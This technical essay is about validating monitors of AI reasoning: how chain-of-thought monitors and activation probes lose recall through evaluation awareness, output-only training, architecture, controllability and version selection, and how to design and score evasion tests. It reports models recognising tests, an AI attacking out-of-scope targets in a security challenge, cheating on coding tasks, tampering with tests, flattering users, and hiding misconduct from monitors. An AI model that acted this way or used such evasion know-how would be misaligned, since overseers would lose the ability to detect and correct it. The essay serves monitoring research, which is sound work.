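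So the argument still applies to tasks that require long chains of difficult reasoning, but developers have to check each new model to see whether it can do the task without writing out its reasoning. These tests used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has already followed with GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. The results don't establish what the newer model needs to write down.

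### Models that recognize a test

All of these measurements come from tests, and models often suspect they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. 凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test before its release. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. The share rose to 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. Apollo saw little misconduct by Astra but concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

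Awareness can distort the validation of an indicator as well as the measurement of behavior. Suppose a model writes openly about misconduct when it thinks it is in a test, but writes little when it thinks the situation is real. Let a be the share of test cases in which it recognizes the test, r_test the monitor's recall in those cases, and r_real its recall when the model thinks the situation is real. The validation will then report

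measured recall = a · r_test + (1 − a) · r_real.

With r_test at 95% and r_real at 40%, measured recall is 67.5% if the model recognizes half of the tests and 92.8% if it recognizes 96% of them. If the model always believes real use is real, recall there is 40% in both cases, so testing overstates recall more when the model is better at recognizing tests. These recall figures are invented. The 96% for Mythos 5.2 counts runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not it concluded that it was.

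OpenAI asked Astra to make its reasoning more or less monitorable on programming tasks where it cheated. Astra could lower the chain-of-thought monitor's recall, the share of cheating it caught, but seemed unable to raise it above the usual level. A model that can only lower recall could still make an indicator look valid by writing normally in tests and revealing less elsewhere.

Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI put Astra in simulated security challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the targets weren't real, the result is weaker evidence about what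 it would do to real ones. AISI couldn't tell how much this suspicion affected Astra's behavior. It also noted that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of the environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.

More realistic tests should reduce the problem. In OpenAI's simulation of past coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. On tasks where neither model's reasoning showed any awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness explains Astra's better behavior.

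But the check uses a monitor of written reasoning to find out whether the model recognized the test, and Astra can often leave things out of its written reasoning. If a model recognizes a test and doesn't write that down, researchers count it as unaware in that run. The same uncertainty applies to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which also bases its findings on pre-release tests.

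## Can an indicator weaken when nothing is trained against it?

An indicator can weaken even if no reward depends on its score and the model isn't trying to hide anything. Activation probes drift during training that never penalizes the model based on their scores, and written reasoning can drift too. A developer can therefore follow the advice not to reward or penalize the reasoning and still end up with a monitor that doesn't work. This can result from penalties on the model's answers, ordinary improvements to the model, or the developer's choice of which version to release.

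### Grading only the answers

Penalizing bad answers can remove the signs of bad behavior from a model's reasoning, even if the grader sees only the final answer to keep pressure off the reasoning. Jacob Drori and colleagues reported this in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025). One reason is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. The other is that the model bases its answer on the reasoning before it, so if innocent reasoning tends to lead to answers that pass, training reinforces innocent reasoning.

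Both effects are visible in the mathematics of policy-gradient training. Let x be the prompt, c the reasoning and y the answer. The model writes the pair with probability π(c | x) · π(y | x, c). If P(y) is the penalty on the answer and λ its weight, the penalty contributes this to the gradient:

−λ · E[P(y) · (∇ log π(c | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, c))].

P depends only on the answer, but it multiplies both terms. The term with π(c | x) makes any reasoning that preceded a penalized answer less likely. The term with π(y | x, c) changes how the model writes an answer given its reasoning, but it adjusts weights that the model also uses to write reasoning.

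An invented example shows how much the first term can do alone. A model sometimes flatters users, and a grader that sees only the answers deducts 1 point for flattery. In 80% of attempts the model's reasoning mentions a plan to please the user, and half of those attempts end in flattery. In the other 20% the reasoning mentions no such plan, and a fifth of them end in flattery. The average penalty is 0.5 points with the plan in writing and 0.2 without it. Under the same simplified picture of reinforcement learning as before, and with everything else equal, ten rounds of training have these effects:

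| | Before training | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the plan | 80% | 17% |
| Answer contains flattery | 44% | 25% |
| Share of flattery that the reasoning reveals | 91% | 33% |

The penalty reduced flattery by almost half. But a monitor that flags flattering answers whenever the reasoning mentions the plan would now raise about four fifths fewer flags and miss two thirds of the flattering answers, even though the grader was never shown the reasoning.

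Drori and colleagues tried a remedy for each effect. One applies the penalty only to the answer's tokens, which removes the term with π(c | x) from the penalty. It looks easy to adopt, but it leaves the shared weights in place. The other uses separate models to write the reasoning and the answer, so that they no longer share weights, but this requires training and running both models. The remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

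In the leaked-hint experiments described earlier, supervising only the outputs was also enough to make Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B obfuscate their reasoning. These are small models, and the size of the effect in frontier training is unknown. The result is consistent with Ryan Greenblatt's guess about why Anthropic's models write out less of their thinking than OpenAI's. An assurance that no grader read the reasoning is useful, but training could still have changed the reasoning.

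### OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that researchers there and elsewhere worried that monitorability might be fragile to changes in training procedure, data sources and scale. Eleven months later, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, and fourteen co-authors (2026), reported on how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect it. The study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

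The study relies on two proxies, which correspond to different ways that chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring can fail. The first is how much a model can do without a CoT, since a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning has no need to write down the evidence a monitor would use. The second is CoT controllability, since a model with good control of its reasoning can write a CoT that omits this evidence.

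Pretraining affects the first proxy. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, and perplexity measures how well it does so on text it has not seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ).

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, they correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

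Pachocki and his co-authors found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model had lower perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence and also describes a strong correlation. A plausible reason is that much human writing states conclusions without showing how the writer reached them. To predict a number given without its calculation, a model has to do some of that calculation internally, and a better predictor has learned to do more of it.

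This kind of correlation can't isolate the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer. That matters less to someone who relies on a CoT monitor than to a scientist. Pretraining is meant to reduce perplexity, so if better pretraining usually comes with more unwritten reasoning, the main way of improving models also makes the monitor less effective, even when no one makes a mistake.

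Some architectural changes have the same effect. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent OpenAI design that lets a model compute for longer before it produces each token of its reasoning. Press reports cited by draganover identify GPT-6 Astra as a looped transformer, a network that passes its activations through the same layers several times. A network with 60 layers can normally perform 60 steps in sequence before it must write something down. If it loops through those layers four times, it can perform 240. The argument that hard tasks force a model to write its reasoning depends on that number being small, so a change of architecture can undermine a safety case based on that argument, even if training data and rewards stay the same.

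The study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase the other proxy, CoT controllability. Pachocki and his co-authors call the two proxies imperfect but conclude that together they suggest models become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

That conclusion calls for some caution. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. The proxies indicate where to look for a loss of recall, but measuring the loss still requires cases of known misconduct.

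### Does reinforcement learning raise or lower controllability?

In March 2026, the study that introduced the CoT-Control benchmark found nearly the opposite. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, controllability fell by more than a factor of ten over the course of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. This looked like good news for monitoring at the time, because the training that improves models' reasoning also seemed to make that reasoning harder to disguise.

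The two findings don't strictly contradict each other. The March result covers one kind of reinforcement learning, and the November result is that reinforcement learning *can* raise controllability. But the sources don't explain why the results differ, and the March study did not establish why the scores were so low.

The most likely explanation is that the reward doesn't depend on how the model reasons. When a program checks only the answer to a mathematics problem, a model earns nothing for obeying an instruction about its reasoning and may lose accuracy if it tries, so the habit of obeying such instructions could easily fade. But commercial models are also trained on many other tasks, including following detailed instructions, and some of what they learn there may carry over to their reasoning, just as pressure on answers does.

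Length probably matters too, since this kind of training often makes reasoning longer and therefore harder to control. But length can't explain the later rise up to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI measured on texts of similar length.

Very little training may be enough to move the score. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) fine-tuned four open models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, on examples of reasoning that followed an instruction. To make them, he let each model solve problems normally and then edited its reasoning to comply, for example by deleting every comma or having another model translate the text. After training on 240 examples, average controllability on the CoT-Control questions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The training instructions came from a different benchmark. One of them closely resembled a test instruction, but leaving it out reduced the gain only from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points.

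Nishimura-Gasparian suspects that the fine-tuning brought out an ability the models already had, since 240 examples are few for learning a new skill. He also points out that a developer is unlikely to train for controllability on purpose, and he did not test whether the models became harder to monitor. Still, the experiment suggests one way model-generated data could have the effect OpenAI found. A developer who edits one model's reasoning before training the next model on it, perhaps to shorten it or fix its style, is also teaching the next model to write reasoning that meets an outside requirement.

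OpenAI's own models had moved without a clear explanation before. Nishimura-Gasparian cites controllability scores of 2.6% for GPT-5, 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and says that OpenAI seemed at least slightly uncertain about the reason. (The score of 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking given earlier was apparently for reasoning of 10,000 characters, which would explain most of the gap.)

Training that has nothing to do with monitors or instructions can also make a model less monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes two such cases. The researchers compressed one model's reasoning and fine-tuned another on synthetic documents (texts written by a language model for the purpose), and both became less monitorable. An extra stage of training that rewarded informative reasoning made both more monitorable, as it had the model trained to evade its monitor, so this kind of loss need not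 be permanent.

Compression is more worrying in practice because developers always have a reason to do it. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a more powerful one with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

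### Revising a model until the audit passes

A team can also weaken an indicator without any training that affects it, by choosing which version of a model to keep. Suppose a team audits each new version, revises any that fail and releases the first that passes. Each step is sensible, but as with the earlier choice among checkpoints, a version may pass because it misbehaves less, because its misbehavior is harder to detect, or by chance.

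To see how much the last two matter, assume that the revisions don't reduce misbehavior and every version misbehaves in 10% of its runs. The audit runs each version 100 times and passes it if a monitor flags at most 4 runs. The monitor raises no false alarms. In most versions it catches 90% of the misbehavior, so it flags 9 runs on average. Each of these versions has only a 4.7% chance of passing, so the audit is fairly strict.

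The audit is much less strict for a team that keeps trying. After 10 such versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 38%, and after 20 it is 62%. Someone who sees only the final report, with 4 flags in 100 runs, can't tell whether the team passed on the first attempt or after repeated failures, so the number of failed audits is part of the evidence.

Now suppose that one version in ten happens to reveal less, so that the monitor catches only 40% of its misbehavior:

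| | Easier to monitor | Harder to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with misbehavior | 10% | 10% |
| Recall of the monitor | 90% | 40% |
| Average flags in 100 runs | 9 | 4 |
| Chance of passing the audit | 4.7% | 62.9% |
| Share of all versions | 90% | 10% |
| Share of versions that pass once | 40% | 60% |
| Share of versions that pass twice | 5% | 95% |

The versions harder to monitor make up a tenth of the candidates but three fifths of those that pass. The monitor's average recall is 85% across all candidates and 60% across those that pass, so recall measured before selection overstates the monitor's recall on the model the team releases.

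A second audit on new runs removes most of the versions that did well in the first by luck but, as with the checkpoints, not those whose misbehavior is harder to see. Showing that all the versions misbehave equally often would take evidence that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as a task in which the misbehavior leaves its own trace.

The example is deliberately harsh, because real revisions often help. A version that misbehaved in 4.4% of runs and was caught 90% of the time would pass about as often as the versions that are harder to monitor. The meaning of a pass therefore depends on whether the team's revisions more often produce versions that misbehave less or versions that are harder to monitor. The lifecycle study gives some reason to expect that newer versions will reveal less.

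OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards. GPT-6.2 Astra has since come out. Safety tests are meant to stop the release of models that fail them, and nothing suggests that OpenAI searched for a version whose reasoning showed fewer warning signs. But GPT-6.2 Astra's results would be easier to interpret with a record of how many candidates OpenAI tested and which indicators it used to choose among them.

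### When a validation expires

AISI defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. A validation likewise applies to one version of a model, with one monitor, one threshold and one kind of work. If any of these changes substantially, the validation no longer applies, much as evidence for a medical marker applies only to its stated context of use.

The change from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra shows how soon this can happen. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer model is better at evading CoT monitoring in some tests. The two models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations, so a developer who looked only at behavior would have seen little reason to retest the monitor. Mowshowitz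 adds that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, so the newer model's gains don't affect all monitors equally.

Changing what a monitor sees can matter as much as changing the model. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulated security test in which AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to review records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the increase, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Persuasive reasoning may have led the monitor to dismiss violations it would otherwise have flagged, and AISI warns that models from one family may share blind spots. Either way, a developer who added the reasoning expecting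 it to help would have made the monitor worse.

It is hard to predict which changes are small enough to ignore. Nishimura-Gasparian's fine-tuning roughly tripled controllability with between 100,000 and 300,000 tokens, a tiny amount for model training. A sensible compromise is to run a quick check after every update and a full validation after a new base model, a new architecture, further reinforcement learning or a change in what the graders reward. OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment, with a safety review before a model advances to the next stage.

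The quick check can be small if it only needs to detect a large loss. Suppose a monitor had 90% recall at its last validation. The developer tries it on 50 new cases of known misconduct and raises an alarm if the monitor misses 12 or more. If recall is still 90%, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.3%. If recall has fallen to 60%, the chance of no alarm is about 0.6%. A fall to 80% would go undetected in about 70% of checks, so the full validation needs many more cases.

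Measuring a monitor's recall on a new model requires examples of misconduct that the new model produced itself. Showing the monitor old transcripts tests only whether the monitor has changed, because the new model may write differently when it misbehaves. For a probe, running old transcripts through the new model is a useful first step because it shows whether the scores have shifted, but it doesn't cover new kinds of misconduct. If the new model no longer cheats on the old test tasks, the developer has to build new ones before it can measure recall.

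Perplexity could give earlier notice, because developers know it before they start the later stages of training. draganover wants all frontier developers to follow OpenAI in publishing how perplexity relates to what their models can do without written reasoning. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until their ability to monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to CoT monitoring.

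## How should an evasion test be designed and scored?

An evasion test measures a safety indicator while something works to lower its score. The basic rules come from machine-learning security, where researchers studied how attackers fool image classifiers by altering pictures, often only slightly. Many papers proposed defenses and reported that known attacks failed against them. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), other researchers quickly disproved most of these claims, which were wrong largely because defenses are hard to test well.

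The central rule is that testers must try to beat the particular defense they are testing. An attack built for older defenses may fail against a new one even if the new one is weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) develops attacks for each of thirteen published defenses and argues that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong test of this kind.

Deliberately searching for failures works better than running more ordinary cases. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but someone who searches for it may find it quickly. Training that penalizes an indicator's score is also a search for such failures.

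A picture of a cat still shows a cat after an attacker alters it, but a language model under pressure to evade an indicator may stop misbehaving. An evasion test therefore has to measure the behavior and the indicator at the same time.

| Step | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the pressure it must survive | Choosing the standard after seeing the results |
| 2. Secure ground truth | Mistaking evasion for better behavior |
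| 3. Fix the threshold on harmless data, without pressure | Choosing a threshold that happens to suit the test cases |
| 4. Measure without pressure | Blaming pressure for an indicator that never worked |
| 5. Raise the pressure in stages | Passing because the pressure was too weak or of only one kind |
| 6. Measure again with the same threshold | Hiding a loss of recall by accepting more false alarms |
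| 7. Retrain the indicator and repeat | Mistaking an outdated indicator for a lost signal, or a temporary repair for a lasting one |
| 8. Record any loss of task ability | Mistaking a broken model for a safe one |

Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a useless defense could satisfy every item. The same is true of these steps.

### The claim and the ground truth

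The claim that a probe is robust is too vague to test. Carlini and colleagues ask for a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do, because no experiment could contradict a robustness claim without one. For an indicator, the claim should name the model version, the behavior, the information the indicator receives, the false positive rate, the required recall, and the kind and amount of pressure. Failure only under stronger pressure than the claim covers is worth knowing about but does not refute the claim.

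The test should assume that whatever is evading the indicator can use full knowledge of it. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Once a probe's score affects a model's reward, the probe's weights are no longer impossible to extract, because every reward carries some information about them.

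*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers also list every link in the argument for a claim and mark it as supported, unsupported or assumed. This prevents them from treating evidence for one property as evidence for another. For example, an experiment may show that activations influence a model's answer without showing that a monitor can tell when the answer is wrong.

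Ground truth is easiest to get when the behavior leaves a trace. In its sabotage test, OpenAI rebuilt some of its internal services in an isolated environment and had a program inspect them afterward to see whether the sabotage had succeeded. It also removed the sabotage orders from the record before the monitor read it, because the monitor could otherwise have scored well just by finding them.

When people have to judge the cases, testers should check how well the judges agree. Li and colleagues asked models to analyze possible security flaws in code and had a jury of three language models judge the analyses. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. On one model's analyses, two human judges had a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The jury's kappa with each human was only about 0.15. The humans'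 disagreement limits how precisely anyone can measure recall, but it doesn't explain the jury's poor performance here.

The monitor's accuracy without pressure also needs to be compared with a simple baseline, because testing a monitor under pressure is a waste of effort if it can't beat that baseline. For that model, the jury assigned exactly the right label 42% of the time, while labeling every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury labeled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses "incorrect".

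A monitor may succeed while relying less on its inputs than it seems to. In a second study by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified which answers a hint had changed, but so did a rule that looked only at the final answer, so this test might not show whether the written reasoning had become uninformative. In the security study, classifiers that read only the text did about as well as activation probes. Testers should be suspicious of a probe like that, because it may only be detecting what the model wrote and could fail as soon as the model writes differently.

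### Setting the threshold

Testers should set the threshold on harmless runs that they don't use again in the test. With 1,000 such runs and a nominal false positive rate of 1%, only 10 runs lie above the threshold, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. Testers can check the rate on a fresh set of harmless runs.

The rate also depends on the kind of text. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), 10% of general text exceeded a probe's threshold, compared with 3.8% of positions in answers full of numbers and 12.7% of positions in chat instructions.

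Harmless cases that resemble harmful ones are the hardest to classify. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes for risky requests each had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on a broad test set. On 70 closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, their AUROCs fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. At their original thresholds, the probes flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests. A test of a probe for cheating should therefore include legitimate work that looks like cheating, such as correcting a faulty test at the user's request.

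After applying pressure, testers measure recall on misconduct and the false positive rate on harmless runs produced under the same pressure, both at the original threshold. These are the rates an operator who changed nothing would see. Testers should reset the threshold only after that, to find out whether the scores still separate misconduct from harmless runs.

### Raising the pressure

Four kinds of pressure cover most of the ways in which an indicator's score can fall while the behavior continues:

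| Kind of pressure | What happens | How to state the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The model learns that someone is monitoring it | How much it learns about the monitor |
| Instruction | The model receives orders to avoid detection | The effort setting, the number of attempts and the help it receives |
| Selection | Testers keep the runs or model versions with the lowest scores | The number of candidates for each one kept |
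| Training | The indicator's score affects the reward | The size of the penalty, the number of training steps and the strength of the KL penalty |

A developer can reasonably start with awareness and instruction, which take few resources and don't change the model's weights. If an indicator already fails there, the developer can skip the training experiment. But the four kinds of pressure don't form a single scale, so results for one can't substitute for results for another. Even one kind can have very different effects across tests. Merely mentioning the monitor lowered recall in OpenAI's decoy-server test but hardly mattered in its knowledge test.

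A passing result means little if the pressure never had a real effect. Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks that carry over with small changes:

- Recall should not rise as the pressure increases. If it does, by more than chance would explain, something is probably wrong with the test.
- Doubling the effort, such as the number of training steps, should make little difference to the final result. If recall is still falling, the test stopped too early.
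- The same pressure should defeat an indicator that the testers deliberately made weak.
- Under extreme pressure, something should give way. With image classifiers, an attack with no limits should always succeed. With a language model, recall may collapse, the misconduct may stop or the model may lose its ability to do the task. If none of these happens, the pressure may not be reaching the model.

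Testers also need to challenge an indicator in ways its designers did not use while building it, since it may have become good at resisting only familiar challenges. OpenAI does this when it tests resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get harmful help from a model. An attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data wrote half of the prompts in each fixed test set.

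A test that trains a model against an indicator needs several training runs, because two runs with the same settings can end differently. They can also lower the indicator's score in different ways. Running the original model on the trained model's text and applying the original probe to its activations, as in the probe experiments described earlier, shows whether the text changed or the trained model's internal processing of it did.

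The testers then retrain the indicator on labeled runs from the model under pressure and measure it on new ones. If recall recovers, the evidence was still there and the old indicator was outdated. If it doesn't, that kind of indicator may no longer be able to pick up the signal. Recovery doesn't show that the retrained indicator would survive continued pressure, so the testers apply the pressure again, this time against the retrained indicator. Several rounds show whether each retrained indicator lasts longer than the one before.

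Task ability matters for interpreting all of this, because a heavy penalty can break a model, as it did in some of the runs by Wong and colleagues. Testers should record how often the model completes honest work and how often its misconduct succeeds. They can then calculate

undetected misconduct = rate of misconduct × (1 − recall).

If misconduct falls from 80% of runs to 10% while the indicator's recall falls from 95% to 40%, undetected misconduct rises only from 4% of runs to 6%, because the drop in misconduct offsets most of the drop in recall. A developer needs to know both the misconduct rate and the recall, because the next model may misbehave more often.

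### Scoring the results

The main score should be recall at a fixed false positive rate, usually one low enough for people to review the alarms. According to *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), this measure can matter more than AUROC in high-stakes uses where monitoring is costly. The test should also report AUROC to show whether changing the threshold could help.

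Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting performance against the amount of pressure. Recall can be plotted this way, with one curve for each kind of pressure. The most useful point on the curve is where recall drops below the claimed level. Two probes may both have 90% recall without pressure and 20% after long training, but one may stay above the claimed level for 400 training steps and the other for only 20. That difference could be decisive for a developer worried about accidentally exposing a model to an indicator.

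The worst result belongs beside the average, and there are two ways to calculate it. The simpler one takes the lowest recall at any stage. The stricter one asks, for each task, whether the indicator caught the misconduct under every kind of pressure:

worst-case recall = (1/n) · Σᵢ minₖ cᵢₖ.

Here n is the number of tasks, and cᵢₖ is 1 if the indicator catches the misconduct on task i under pressure k and 0 if it misses. Suppose an indicator misses 10 of 100 tasks under instruction and 10 different tasks under selection. Recall is 90% at both stages, but worst-case recall is 80%. Carlini and colleagues prefer this stricter calculation because a real adversary can choose the best approach for each task. The calculation can include only tasks on which the model misbehaved at every stage.

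Repeated attempts make the difference larger. OpenAI reports its adaptive jailbreak results by the number of attempts the attacker is allowed, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. By the same standard, a monitor with 99% recall has a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 independent attempts at misconduct.

### What zero misses can show

An indicator that catches all 300 test cases has a measured recall of 100%, but its true miss rate may be above zero. If the true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

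(1 − m)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%.

Doctors use a shortcut called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the upper bound on a complication's risk as 3/n when none of n patients has had it and n is above 30. The bound is 1% for 300 patients and 0.1% for 3,000.

The bound applies only to cases like those in the sample. If all 300 came from models that were told to evade the indicator, the result gives no bound for models trained against the indicator. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* notes that a report of zero events also depends on how thoroughly researchers looked for them. An indicator can appear to miss nothing because the ground truth missed the same cases.

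Three hundred runs spread across ten tasks are not 300 independent cases, because an indicator that misses one run of a task will probably miss others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that on popular language-model tests, standard errors that account for related questions can be more than three times as large as those that don't. Since a standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, tripling it is equivalent to cutting 300 cases to about 33. With no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate would then be around 9%.

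When a test has some misses, testers should report an interval for recall. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) works through an example in which a model identifies 264 of 300 true cases, a recall of 88%. The textbook formula gives a 95% interval of 84.3% to 91.7%. This formula becomes unreliable near 0% and 100%. If the model identified all 300 cases, the interval would have zero width, even though its true recall could be below 100%.

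The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It gives 83.8% to 91.2% for 264 of 300, and 98.7% to 100% for 300 of 300. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson interval and the similar Jeffreys interval performed best on small sets of simulated yes-or-no results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least the stated coverage but is often wider than necessary. The extra width may be acceptable when a missed case could do serious harm.

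### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

The most developed framework for the measurement without pressure comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2025. A model performs a task, a second model answers a question about what the first one did, and a grader provides the ground truth. OpenAI used the framework for GPT-6 Astra and describes three types of evaluation:

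- An intervention evaluation changes something in the model's environment, such as by adding a hint, and asks whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- A process evaluation uses a task with few valid routes to a solution, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and asks whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- An outcome-property evaluation uses a task in which some property of the output can be measured reliably, such as whether code cheats its tests, and asks whether the monitor can predict it.

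The intervention type has the least direct ground truth. A model that gives the hinted answer might have given it anyway, so researchers have to compare answers with and without the hint. OpenAI filters the data to reduce the influence of cases where random variation hides the effect. It treats a result as unreliable if fewer than 10% of cases show a detectable effect.

OpenAI summarizes a monitor's performance with a metric called g-mean². The g-mean is the geometric mean of the monitor's recall and its true negative rate, the share of harmless cases it correctly passes. Squaring it gives

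g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate).

A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flags everything has a recall of 1 but scores 0, because it also flags every harmless case. One that flags cases at random scores at most 0.25. It is therefore hard to raise the score just by flagging more or fewer cases.

In the original evaluations, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and monitorability generally improved as models wrote longer reasoning. OpenAI found the same with Astra. But Astra generally scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, even with monitors that saw everything, and scored higher only with monitors that saw just its actions.

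A combined score can hide a low recall. Take an invented monitor before and after a model update:

| | Recall | False positive rate | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90% | 40% | 0.54 |
| After the update | 55% | 2% | 0.54 |

The monitor now misses more than four times as many cases, but the score hasn't changed. A very high score on a single test does rule out low recall, since g-mean² can't exceed recall, but a high average over several tests can still include one with low recall. Nine scores of 0.95 and one of 0.05 average 0.86, even if the 0.05 is for the most dangerous behavior. The score also barely reflects false alarms at the rates that matter in practice. With recall at 90%, raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 3% lowers the score only from 0.90 to 0.87 but produces thirty times as many false alarms.

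OpenAI examined what produced its own scores and found several such cases. Astra appeared more monitorable than Sol on one set of coding tasks, but the difference came from false alarms, because Sol's reasoning looked suspicious even in harmless runs. In a test that involved leaking confidential figures, the action monitor did better on Astra because Astra hid its leaks less skillfully. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra was trying any less hard to hide them. A third difference came mostly from two missed cases.

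OpenAI does not report an outcome-property result with fewer than three true cases, which is a very low minimum. Even if a monitor catches all three, the 95% lower bound on its recall is only 37%. Anyone judging an indicator by g-mean² should therefore ask for the recall, the false positive rate and the number of true cases in each test.

### A completed report for an invented probe

Suppose a laboratory wants to use an activation probe to detect when a coding model, M, tampers with software tests. The model, the probe and all the numbers in this example are invented.

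| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At a 1% false positive rate, the probe catches at least 80% of runs in which M tampers with tests |
| Pressure the claim covers | Awareness, instruction, selection from 20 runs, and 500 training steps with a penalty as large as the task reward |
| What the probe reads | The activations of the version of M under test |
| Ground truth | A program that M cannot reach compares the test files before and after each run |
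| Threshold | The score that 50 of 5,000 harmless runs exceeded |
| Check on the threshold | 23 of 2,000 new harmless runs exceeded it (1.15%, interval 0.8% to 1.7%) |
| Baseline | A classifier that reads only M's text catches 78% without pressure |
| Check on the pressure | The same training cut that classifier's recall to 2% |

At each stage, the testers collected 300 runs with tampering. For the first four stages, every run came from a different task. For the last stage, they trained five copies of M and took 60 runs from each.

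| Pressure | Caught | Recall | 95% interval | False positive rate | Honest tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 285 of 300 | 95% | 91.9% to 96.9% | 1.2% | 62% |
| Awareness | 279 of 300 | 93% | 89.5% to 95.4% | 1.1% | 62% |
| Instruction | 264 of 300 | 88% | 83.8% to 91.2% | 1.3% | 60% |
| Selection | 216 of 300 | 72% | 66.7% to 76.8% | 0.1% | 61% |
| Training | 105 of 300 | 35% | about 0% to 75% | 0.4% | 58% |

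For each task, the testers selected the run with the lowest probe score out of 20. If the probe's misses had been random, this would have cut recall to about 36%. Recall stayed at 72%, so the misses must be concentrated in certain tasks, which the testers list for the probe's designers.

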